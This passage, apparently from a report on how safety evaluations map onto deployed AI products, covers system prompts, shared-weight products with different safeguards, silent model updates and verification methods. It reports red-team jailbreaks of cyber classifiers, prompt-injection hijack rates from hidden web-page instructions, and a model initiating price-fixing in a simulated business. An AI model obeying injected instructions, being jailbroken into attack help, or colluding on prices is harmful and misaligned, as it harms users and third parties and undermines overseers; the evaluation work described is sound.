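Real prompts mostly had this kind of effect. Average c was 0.553 under the prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 under those that favoured refusing, and it was lower under the latter in all 13 models. At a typical d′ of 2.4, this shift raises the refusal rate from about 74% to 82% for harmful requests and from about 4% to 7% for harmless ones. Clearer prompts also made models readier to refuse but had no significant effect on d′.

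The kind of prompt had a small effect on d′, which averaged 2.46 when the prompt favoured answering and 2.25 when it told the model to answer only with good evidence. An evaluator who knows a model's d′ under one of these prompts can therefore roughly estimate it under another, but she has less reason to assume that the refusal rate will stay the same.

The choice of model affected c more than the kind of prompt did. After the other factors were set aside, the model accounted for 94% of the remaining variation in c and the kind of prompt for 29%. (These shares were calculated separately, so they can add up to more than 100%.) This gives some support to the view that a product's behaviour under a given prompt is partly due to its model's weights. But all the prompts in the experiment were meant to encourage sensible behaviour, and instructions like those added to Grok might have had a much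 larger effect.

The experiment also differs from the Grok case because it measured how often models refused harmful requests, whereas Grok sometimes brought up Nazism unprompted. The main judge of the answers was Llama 3.1 8B, one of the 13 models tested, and the judging panel's final labels matched a human rater's on only 72 of 105 answers.

The New York Times ran a test closer to the incident, though it measured political leaning instead of safety. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters accessed Grok through its API, gave it system prompts that xAI had used at different times, and asked it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Grok would not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when it was given the 16 May prompt, but it answered the question when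 given the 6 July prompt.

By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right and about a third to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Grok 4 had replaced Grok 3 two days earlier, so the comparison isolates the effect of the prompts only if the reporters used the same model throughout.

### Which developers publish their prompts

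xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after an earlier incident. In May 2025, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, and promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review.

These measures did not let outsiders see the cause of the July incident. Willison found that the line about offending people, which xAI blamed for the posts, had never appeared in the published prompts. Anyone who read those prompts on 8 July would have seen the lines from 6 July and probably blamed them, as he did. He advised xAI to publish new prompts automatically whenever it deployed them.

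In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* reported that Anthropic and xAI published system prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not publish them for their leading systems. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, had reported in July that DeepSeek did not disclose the prompt of its own hosted service either. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so other hosts can write their own prompts.

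Anthropic's published prompts also don't apply to its API, and Willison observed that they omit descriptions of the model's tools. In April 2026 he called Anthropic the only major AI company to publish the prompts of its chat products, although xAI still lists Grok prompts on GitHub. He has also quoted OpenAI's instructions for its programming tool, Codex, which forbid the model to mention goblins or raccoons unless clearly relevant.

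Even with the complete, current prompt, a customer would not know which prompt the developer used in its safety tests. The developer may have run the tests through the API with a different prompt or none. The customer can match the tests to the product only if the system card gives the text of the test prompt or identifies it by version and date. Grok 4 came out on 9 July without any such card, as Willison pointed out the next day.

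## Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5: one model with two levels of safeguards

Some developers say which configuration they tested. Anthropic's *System Card* of 9 June 2026 covers two products that run on the same weights. Claude Fable 5 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of vetted partners, at first those who defend important software. Anthropic ran some tests on Mythos 5 without safeguards, to measure what the model can do, and others on Fable 5 with safeguards, to measure what the public gets.

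### What happens when Fable's safeguards trigger

Fable's extra safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). The cybersecurity safeguards have two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations. It sends anything suspicious to a language model trained to recognise misuse, and whether the conversation is blocked depends on both results.

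What the user then sees depends on how she reached Fable:

- In Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app tells her so.
- Through the API, she gets a refusal with a reason. Developers can turn on an automatic fallback to another model or write their own.
- Some other interfaces always fall back to Opus, and the customer cannot change this.

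In its launch announcement, Anthropic reports that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable performs as well as Mythos in the rest. But it says Fable falls back on most requests about biology and chemistry. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls the range of biology questions affected "sometimes comically" broad. A pharmacy whose customers often ask about medicines could therefore find that the safeguards trigger in far more than 5% of its sessions. If it built its product on the API and kept the default settings, customers whose questions triggered the safeguards would get no answer.

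Fable passes high-risk requests to Opus 4.8, which limits the help a user gets to roughly what Opus 4.8 already offered. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) overstates this limit when it says Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete those requests. Opus 4.8 completed some of the attacks in Anthropic's own cyber tests.

### What the name "Mythos" covers

Partners who defend software get Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists, which it describes in one place as access to Mythos 5 and in another as access to Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards. The biologists' version would keep the cyber safeguards. A security engineer and a biologist could therefore both be using "Mythos 5" with different safeguards. In most of the system card's tests, "Mythos 5" refers to the weights with no safeguards.

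The ambiguity remains in the next version. On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it called "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards" (quoted in Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*). The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes Mythos 5.1 as having more permissive safeguards, while the section on test methods describes it as having none. The same name refers to a product in the summary and to a test object in the methods section.

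Direct access to Mythos 5.1 is limited to vetted users, and at launch only a set of US organisations had it, as tbreak reported. However, all of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos 5.1, scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for people to review. These customers can use Mythos 5.1 without direct access to it, so the product's scaffold presumably helps restrict what they can do.

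### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for these weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-1. It judges that Mythos 5 has not crossed CB-2, but says this is much less clear than for previous models. It adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

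These two statements are compatible, because a model can make a team of experts faster and more likely to succeed without replacing any of them. But the evidence puts Mythos 5 close to the threshold. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed ways to protect rice from an imagined engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with a general biologist did better than all three teams with a specialist in plant disease. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. However, Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes carried out plans after identifying flaws in them. Six teams are also too few to show reliably that the model makes up for missing expertise.

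Both threshold judgements are about the weights without safeguards. Anthropic also concludes that the risk of a catastrophe from new weapons is low, but that conclusion is about the whole release and relies partly on Fable's classifiers. Someone who stole the weights could use the model without those classifiers, and Anthropic thinks a determined state with large resources could have a significant chance of obtaining the biological capabilities by stealing the weights.

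Some of the evidence comes from a model whose weights differ from those of both products. The exercise with rice used the final Mythos 5, but the trials with would-be attackers and the automated tests for known weapons used an earlier "helpful-only" version, which Anthropic had not trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic expected this version and the final Mythos 5 to have similar dangerous capabilities but did not compare them directly.

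### Cyber capability and cyber safeguards

Anthropic ran all the cyber capability tests in the June card on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off. In one test, the model had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts (221 of 250), and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The 88.4% figure applies to the weights and to partners who have Mythos 5 for security work, but not to ordinary users of Fable.

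The card gives no cyber scores for Fable. Anthropic concludes that Fable performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the classifiers trigger consistently and Opus then takes over. On ExploitBench, a benchmark of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged Fable in 407 of 410 runs. But they did so after 27 turns on average, so the stronger model had already done some work before Opus took over. In a separate test that blocked flagged requests instead of rerouting them, Anthropic found that Fable made no progress on cyber tasks. This suggests that the early turns helped little, at least when nobody was trying to get around the safeguards.

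Other tests did involve people trying to get around the safeguards. The launch announcement says that more than 1,000 hours of outside attacks in a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks most or all cyber tasks. In the card, Anthropic attributes roughly 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts to a public contest in which people attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, although a reader of the announcement would naturally assume that the attacks were on Fable. The private contest on Fable itself received 2,000 submissions. The two models had the same classifier but different probes, since a probe is built for the activations of one model.

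UK AISI tested Fable's final cyber safeguards. Within hours, its testers found a jailbreak that worked for single questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably make it finish a long one.

### Refusals and system prompts

For refusals, Anthropic tested both products through the API without a system prompt. It also tested Fable with a near-final version of the prompt used on claude.ai, its website for the general public:

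| Configuration | Safe responses to single harmful requests | Appropriate conversations about suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, API, no system prompt | 97.09% | 54% |
| Fable 5, API, no system prompt | 96.94% | 58% |
| Fable 5, claude.ai, system prompt | 98.51% | 96% |

Each conversation had many turns, and another model played the user. Both API figures have a margin of error of 14 percentage points, so the small difference between Mythos and Fable could easily be chance. The difference between Fable on the API and Fable on claude.ai is much too large to be chance. In these conversations, the system prompt affected the results far more than the safeguards that distinguish Fable from Mythos.

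The claim that Fable 5 handles conversations about suicide well is therefore true on claude.ai but not when a developer uses the API without safety instructions. Anthropic encourages these developers to add system prompts comparable to its own. It also warns that the results describe Fable as of early June 2026, because it updates system prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from its models.

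### Alignment

The alignment tests measure behaviour such as deceiving users, cooperating with misuse and undermining safeguards. Anthropic ran most of them on Mythos 5 without its external safeguards and found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. In the launch announcement, Anthropic infers that Fable's level "will be similar" because the underlying model is the same.

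This inference is reasonable for what the model does on its own initiative when no classifier intervenes. It is weaker for cooperation with misuse, which the classifiers are meant to prevent. Anthropic therefore ran a smaller test with safeguards on, in which another AI system tried about 440 times to get each model to help with something harmful. Fable was less susceptible than Opus 4.8, but Opus took over in more than half of Fable's conversations, so the result describes Fable, Opus and the classifiers working together rather than the shared weights alone.

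An outside test by Andon Labs shows how to separate the model's behaviour from the effects of its safeguards. Fable ran a simulated vending-machine business against other models and was the only one to initiate price-fixing, which it called "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". No request in this test triggered a fallback, so Anthropic could attribute the behaviour entirely to the underlying model. An evaluator who records fallbacks can tell when a result for Fable also applies to the weights it shares with Mythos.

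### Scores that include a fallback model

Fable's capability scores include any work that Opus 4.8 did after a fallback. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Opus took over in 20.9% of Fable's trials. The combined score is

score = (1 − r) × a + r × b

where r is the share of trials with a fallback, a is the average score in trials that Fable finished alone and b is the average in trials that Opus finished. If a was 88.0%, the same as Mythos's overall average, then b was about 70%. That is well below Opus's usual 82.7%, perhaps because the flagged tasks were harder or because it is difficult to take over halfway through.

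The score also depends on what the software does after a block. If the software had refused, as the API does by default, and each refusal had counted as a failure, b would have been 0. Even with perfect results in every other trial, Fable would then have scored 79.1%, which is less than Opus 4.8 scored by itself.

Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models by a combined Intelligence Index, lists "Claude Fable 5 (with fallback)" at an average cost of $2.75 per task. It later added the same "with fallback" label to Claude Opus 5.5. Judging by how Fable works, the label means that a second model may answer when safeguards block the first, and that its answers count towards the score. If so, the Opus 5.5 score describes a system of two models with classifiers, not the weights of Opus 5.5 alone. That score suits customers who use the same fallback. To estimate how Opus 5.5 performed by itself,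 a reader would also need to know which model took over and how often, and the label includes neither.

OpenAI also offers different levels of access to GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while selected users get wider access. Unlike Fable and Mythos, the two versions share a name, so it could be correct to say both that "Astra" can carry out a cyberattack and that "Astra" refuses to help with one. A refusal would also normally score zero on a cyber benchmark, whereas a request rerouted to a weaker model can still earn marks for that model's answer. Two products with equally capable underlying models and equally strict safeguards could therefore receive different scores only because one refuses and the other reroutes.

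### One card for the weights or one for each product

A single card for shared weights avoids repeating expensive tests, such as the trials with biologists, when nothing relevant has changed. It also makes the worst case public. A card for Fable alone could have accurately reported that the product gives attackers little more help than Opus 4.8, without disclosing that the same weights can produce working Firefox attacks in 88.4% of attempts. This matters even to readers who never use Mythos, because safeguards can fail and thieves can steal weights.

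A card for each product would be more useful to the pharmacist, because test results for the shared weights don't cover how often Fable blocks questions about medicines, what her customers see when it does, or how well Opus 4.8 answers in its place.

Safeguards can also change much faster than weights. The original June card described a safeguard that would make Claude less effective at developing frontier AI models without being "visible to the user", according to text a reader copied into the Hacker News thread *System Card*. By 11 June, Anthropic had replaced this safeguard with a fallback to Opus and revised the card. In a test of attacks using hidden instructions in web pages, the attacks hijacked Mythos 5 in 29.7% of attempts without safeguards, in 6.5% with the existing safeguards and in none with an updated set that Anthropic planned to introduce. A product card that gave the 6.5%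 figure would have been out of date as soon as the update arrived.

Giving each product a separate card would also quickly produce many cards. Fable in the apps, Fable on the API with and without fallback, Mythos for security work and Mythos for biology would already need five, and each new scaffold or system prompt could add another. The five cards would mostly repeat the same results, and a reader would have to compare them all to find the few that differed.

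A joint card with a short, dated supplement for each product would keep most of the advantages of both joint and separate cards. Anthropic would test the capabilities of the weights once and repeat only the tests whose results a product's safeguards or system prompt could change. Each supplement would state what happens when a safeguard blocks a request, including which model takes over and how often this happens in each subject. The fallback rate on questions about medicines would tell the pharmacist more than an average over all sessions.

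## Model names that do not fix what is served

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. In its announcement, Meta reported that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

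People who downloaded Maverick got a different version from the one on LMArena, and soon noticed that it lacked the other's expressive, emoji-filled style. On 8 April, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The comparisons showed that the ranked version consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena changed its rules and added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

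Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not forbid customised versions, and that Meta had correctly labelled this one "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". But there was no notice that the result did not apply to the free model.

Each ranking was correct for a version of Maverick, but people confused the two because they shortened the longer name. The statements also didn't make clear whether Meta had customised the weights, the system prompt or both. A builder with the downloaded weights could reproduce the customised version only if Meta had changed just the prompt and she could obtain it.

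### Snapshots and aliases

Customers of an API put a model's name in each request. The name may identify a snapshot, which is one fixed version, or it may be an alias, which the provider can later point to another version. OpenAI's API, for example, offers the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 and the alias gpt-5. An alias lets customers get newer versions without editing their software, but someone who tests an alias today and again next year may have tested two different models.

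*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) follows the alias deepseek-chat through DeepSeek's public release notes. DeepSeek has used the name since May 2024, but the model behind it changed across ten documented releases in 19 months. At one point DeepSeek pointed both deepseek-chat and a second alias, deepseek-coder, to DeepSeek V2.5, so an evaluator who tested both names then would have tested the same model twice.

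An alias works like the title "Lord Mayor of London", which different people hold in turn. "The Lord Mayor speaks French" may be true one year and false the next because someone new holds the title. Similarly, "deepseek-chat passed the test" needs a date and a record of which release the name referred to on that date. DeepSeek's release notes provide much of that record, so its customers could look up these changes.

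A model's name does not always show whether it is an alias. Abraham and Bucknall list claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias, but elsewhere they report that Anthropic's undated names have referred to fixed snapshots since the Claude 4.6 generation. A customer has to check the provider's documentation to find out which kind of name she is using.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for scientists. GPT-4o had three dated versions, and the default could change whenever OpenAI released another. Scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of whether numbers are prime varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Using a dated version solves this problem only while the provider keeps it available. Both of those versions of GPT-3.5 are gone, so nobody can repeat the experiments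 on them.

### Different behaviour under one dated name

A snapshot's name may also fail to determine how the product behaves. *The name is not the model*, a forum post, reports a test that sent the same 100 harmful requests to gemini-3.1-pro-preview through Google's own API and through OpenRouter, the service that passes requests on to hosts. On both routes, the same system prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible. Eleven language models judged the answers. By their median verdict, the model gave harmful answers to 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google.

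The author then tested two of Google's services separately through OpenRouter. Both reported the same dated version, gemini-3.1-pro-preview-20260219, but one complied with about 27% of the requests and the other with a few percent. The rate also changed over time. In five measurements over 12 days, the model under that name complied with 57, 57, 35, 39 and 19 of the 100 requests.

Chance affected individual answers, since 36 of the 100 verdicts changed between the first two measurements while the total stayed at 57. But chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 57 to 19. OpenRouter may have sent requests to different services on different days, and the labels for the two Google services came from OpenRouter. The author suspects a difference in prompts or policies, although the weights could also differ. The experiment shows that a dated name can fail to fix behaviour, but it covers only one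 model and one router, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Audits of public documentation

Abraham and Bucknall call a change to a deployed system a silent update if it materially affects what users see and the company does not publicly disclose it. The change may be to the weights, but also to a system prompt, a classifier or the rules that decide which model answers. To find out whether outsiders could notice such changes, they scored nine developers and seven hosts on what they publish. These were some of the results for the developers:

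| What the developer provides | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documentation of names that customers can use to fix a version | 5 |
| Terms of service that allow outside benchmarking | 3 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias refers to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to trace an API response to the evaluation of the version that produced it | 0 |
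| A usage policy tied to particular model versions | 0 |

They also tested whether each developer had a chain of custody, a term that police use for the record of who has handled a piece of evidence. They took the developer's latest public safety evaluation and checked three conditions:

- The document names a unique identifier for the version that the developer evaluated.
- Customers can still reach that version through the API.
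- The document describes the methods in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the evaluation.

A chain exists only if all three conditions hold, and Abraham and Bucknall found no complete chain at any of the nine developers. The last condition in particular protects against a vague report, but a developer could meet all three and still serve something else under the model's name, so they also looked for a public way to trace an API response back to the right evaluation.

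Even for a well-documented model, it can be unclear which version was tested. OpenAI's 40-page system card for GPT-5 gives detailed safety scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but does not state which dated snapshot produced them. API customers can choose gpt-5-2025-08-07, but an auditor with both the card and API access cannot tell whether the scores came from that snapshot.

Anthropic states in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards, so they may describe a version that no customer can use. Customers also have only Anthropic's word that the API serves the snapshot it names, because Anthropic supplies the name returned with each response.

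One person did all the scoring, and a co-author then checked only whether the cited evidence supported the scores. At least one error remains, because the number of developers that document behaviour changes by version is four in a sentence and three in the code beside it. The zeros are more reliable than the totals, because the researchers searched documents, archived pages and software references for counterexamples to each zero. A zero means that they found no public evidence, so the company may still keep good internal records.

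The total scores can also mislead. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 of 37 points, but its evaluation did not identify the snapshot. Cohere had the highest percentage of applicable points, but its terms of use forbid benchmarking. A buyer should look at the questions about connecting a test to a product instead of the ranking if that connection is what they need.

Hosts add further differences. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently on the two services. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI stated the precision of the models it runs. It serves gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq serves the same model at an undisclosed precision. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon listed it until 10 September. A model may therefore still be available from another host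 after its developer announces its withdrawal.

A second audit, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (ICML 2026), reached a similar conclusion about seven developers and six hosts. Its standard requires a named version that the developer evaluated, a version identifier that customers can see in the API, and an account of which changes lead to a new evaluation or limit the old one. None of the 13 companies met this standard in their public documents. The two audits probably cover many of the same companies and rely on the same kind of evidence, so the second is only a partial check on the first.

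The second audit also includes four small experiments on deployed models. One looked at answers that steer the user towards something safer without refusing, which an evaluator who counts only refusals would miss. Another compared DeepSeek V3 across API endpoints, a third compared languages within one deployment, and the fourth repeated the same questions over 30 days with settings meant to remove random variation. Behaviour varied in each respect, but outsiders could not determine the cause because no public record ties the service to a particular evaluated version.

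Variation between languages differs from the rest because a model can answer differently in Welsh and English with exactly the same configuration. An evaluator needs to test in more languages to find these differences, since a better version number would not reveal them.

### Hashes and secure hardware

A hash is a short string of characters that a standard calculation produces from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash completely, and in practice nobody can find two different files with the same hash. Two weights files are the same if they contain the same bits in the same order, so if a developer published the hash of the file it tested, anyone with a copy could confirm that they had the same file.

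Different hashes show that two files differ, but not whether the difference matters. The 16-bit and FP8 copies of Beam refused harmful requests at almost the same rate, but their hashes would be completely different.

A hash of the weights file does not cover the system prompt, scaffold, safeguards or sampling settings. It also does not show the precision at which the model runs, because software can round the weights as it loads them. Michaelov and colleagues note that hardware and software versions can also change a model's behaviour. A developer could hash the system prompt and the scaffold's code too, but those hashes would not cover a classifier that another company runs or a document collection that changes every day.

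Among the companies in *Silent Updates*, the host Replicate had the strongest versioning system. It identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash with her results, and a customer can later request the same version. But the customer never sees the files on Replicate's machines, so she has to trust that the version with that hash is the one answering her.

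Hardware attestation reduces this need for trust. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose contents the host's staff cannot secretly change. In outline, a check works like this:

1. The host loads the software and the weights into the isolated area.
2. The processor computes hashes of what the host has loaded and signs them with a key that the manufacturer built in.
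3. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with published ones.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how much the protection slows a model by running Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA processor with and without it. With 64 requests at a time, the protected version produced 943 word fragments per second instead of 971, about 3% fewer. The wait for the first fragment rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, output fell by about 15%, but a busy commercial host would rarely handle only one request at a time.

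The customer still has to trust the manufacturer of the processor. She also needs published hashes for the weights and for the software that runs them. Someone must have inspected that software, because a signed hash of a faulty program proves only that the faulty program is running. Above all, the host has to offer the service.

Attestation covers only what the host loads into the protected area. If the pharmacy runs its scaffold on its own computers, or a filter on another server alters the answers, the signed hashes don't cover those parts. They also don't show how the model behaves, so the customer still depends on the evaluator's tests for that.

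Cryptographers can prove, without special hardware, that a computer performed a given calculation, but this has been very slow for neural networks. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) cites a system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a model with 68 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of Llama 3 8B. *Sable* works with a much larger model, but its proof still covers only the calculation it describes.

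### Statistical tests of an API's answers

Most customers have only the API's answers to tell them which model they are using. When Cai and colleagues asked models to identify themselves, the models usually gave their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of attempts to learn their size or precision succeeded. A system prompt could also make a model identify itself as one from another company.

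Another approach is to run the weights locally and compare the answers word for word. The researchers tried this with two models and 100 prompts, setting the software to always pick the most probable word fragment. The APIs' answers never exactly matched those from the local copies. Small differences in hardware and software can change one fragment, which then changes the rest of the answer. Requiring an exact match is therefore too strict, because even an honest host could fail.

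Gao and colleagues instead compare large sets of answers. In a typical test, they took 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and had the model continue each one ten times, once on their own computers with the published weights and once through the API. They measured the similarity of two continuations by counting the positions at which both have the same word fragment, or the same character if the API returns only text. They then calculated:

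distance = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the API set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

Suppose two reference answers to the same prompt agree on average at 12 positions, two API answers at 14, and a reference answer and an API answer at 11. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 11) = 4. If both sets came from the same model with the same settings, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. To check whether a distance of 4 could be due to chance, the evaluator can pool the answers, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance. If fewer than 5% of a thousand random splits give a distance of 4 or more, she concludes that the API is serving something different.

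In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test's median chance of detecting a changed model was 77.4%. The changes included quantisation and watermarking, which subtly alters a model's word choices so that its text can be recognised. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models. An endpoint is one model as offered by one host. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as the reference. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from another company, was. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang is one of Together AI's founders and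 states that the researchers did not share the work with any of the hosts before publication.

A failed test does not show that a host secretly replaced the model, because a different precision, a watermark or an error in the sampling software could also cause the failure. For instance, Perplexity's answers varied less than the reference answers, possibly because of the sampling settings. Cai and colleagues also warn that differences between hosts' software can make an honest host fail.

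Passing the test also does not prove that the model is the one named. When Cai and colleagues ran the same kind of test on smaller models, it detected an 8-bit copy in fewer than 20% of simulations. A host that substitutes another model only some of the time is even harder to catch. Cai and colleagues found that log probabilities, the model's figures for how likely each word fragment was, reveal small changes better than text does. But many APIs provide few or none of these figures, and the evaluator needs the original weights for comparison.

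Newer tests try to detect more with less information. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), the evaluator ranks each API answer among answers from the reference model. If both come from the same model, every rank should be equally common. This test detected a 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B more reliably than earlier ones, including when the copy supplied only some of the answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) presents a test that needs only one word fragment per answer. When asked for a random number, language models give some numbers more often than others, and the frequencies differ between models. These frequencies can help identify both a model's family and the particular model.

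Tests of which model a service is running matter most when users can't tell where the service gets its models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. It found 17 of them in use in 187 research papers. It then audited 24 endpoints from three of the services by comparing their answers to selected prompts with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed this check, and three more deviated substantially from the official model. On a test of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through each of the three services. The measured harmfulness of answers was sometimes lower than the official model's and sometimes nearly twice as high, so a safety researcher using such a service could underestimate or overestimate how harmful the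 official model's answers are.

Identifying a model from its answers is probabilistic, so Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model as evidence of substitution but not proof. They did not test the other 14 services.

### What the statistical tests can miss

A statistical test can detect differences in any part of the configuration that affects the answers, including the system prompt and the safeguards, which a hash of the weights leaves out, but it cannot identify which part caused a difference. It also covers only the kinds of prompts the evaluator used. For example, a test that has the model continue an article about a bank would miss a filter that acts only on questions about drugs.

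*The name is not the model* argues that an equality test would certify the weights and miss the prompts or filters that determine whether an answer is harmful. This is right if the evaluator tests only harmless prompts. But the test by Gao and colleagues works with any prompts, and the paper itself found the gap between 57% and 12% by comparing answers from two routes, which is an informal equality test. An evaluator who wants to know whether a safety result carries over should therefore use requests like those in the original safety evaluation. She should also compare rates of harmful answers as well as the wording, because a harmless change in style could make an endpoint fail the test.

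The pharmacist would have trouble using the test on her finished product, because her system prompt and document search are meant to make its answers differ from those of the bare weights. She could check the host's part of the configuration by testing the host's API without these additions. She would need reference answers from an evaluation of the whole product to check her own part.

A pass also applies only to the period of the test. Zhang and colleagues make this point about shadow APIs, whose operators can change the model behind a name at any time, but it also applies to aliases. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that tests of a model's visible answers cannot reliably determine whether it will stay aligned after an update. A customer who learns of an update therefore needs new tests, even if the old results were good.

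An evaluator can detect some updates without access to the weights by regularly asking a service the same questions and comparing the answers over time. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, did this for GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the last in both English and Chinese. They asked about more than 400 social issues and found changes in refusals that the companies had not announced. The evaluator will not notice if the service already differed from the evaluated version when she began.

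Contracts can hinder such checks. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking. Cohere does so explicitly, while the other five forbid customers to use the service to develop competing products, in terms that might be broad enough to cover benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and according to press reports, Anthropic's concerns included benchmarking.

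Each of these checks needs a reference. Anyone with enough computing power can produce reference answers from Llama's published weights, but only OpenAI can do so for GPT-5. OpenAI could still publish a hash of the weights it tested without revealing the weights, and attested hardware could then confirm to customers that the weights being served match that hash. Without a hash in the system card, a customer with a valid attestation would know that the same file was running today as yesterday, but not whether OpenAI had ever tested it.

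## The EU AI Act: models, systems and modifications

Most records that would connect a safety test to a product on sale are voluntary, but the EU AI Act makes some of them compulsory. The Act, adopted in June 2024, regulates both general-purpose AI models and AI systems (European Union, 2024). A change to either can require a company to repeat an assessment, or can make a different company responsible. Companies therefore need to know when a changed model or system still counts as the one that was assessed.

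### Models and the systems built on them

*Article 3* of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of tasks competently and can be built into many different systems.

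The European Commission, which enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, uses training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) as a guide to which models count as general-purpose. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. One exception is a model that can only transcribe speech, which is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ operations.

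Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, a model becomes an AI system only once it has other components, such as a user interface. The weights of M therefore belong to one regulated model but can be part of many regulated systems.

The provider of a model or system is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. OpenAI develops the model GPT-6 Astra and sells the system ChatGPT, so it is the provider of both and has the duties for each. If another firm builds a product on Astra, OpenAI remains the provider of the model and that firm becomes the provider of its own system.

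| Regulated object | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI model | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data | 2 August 2025 |
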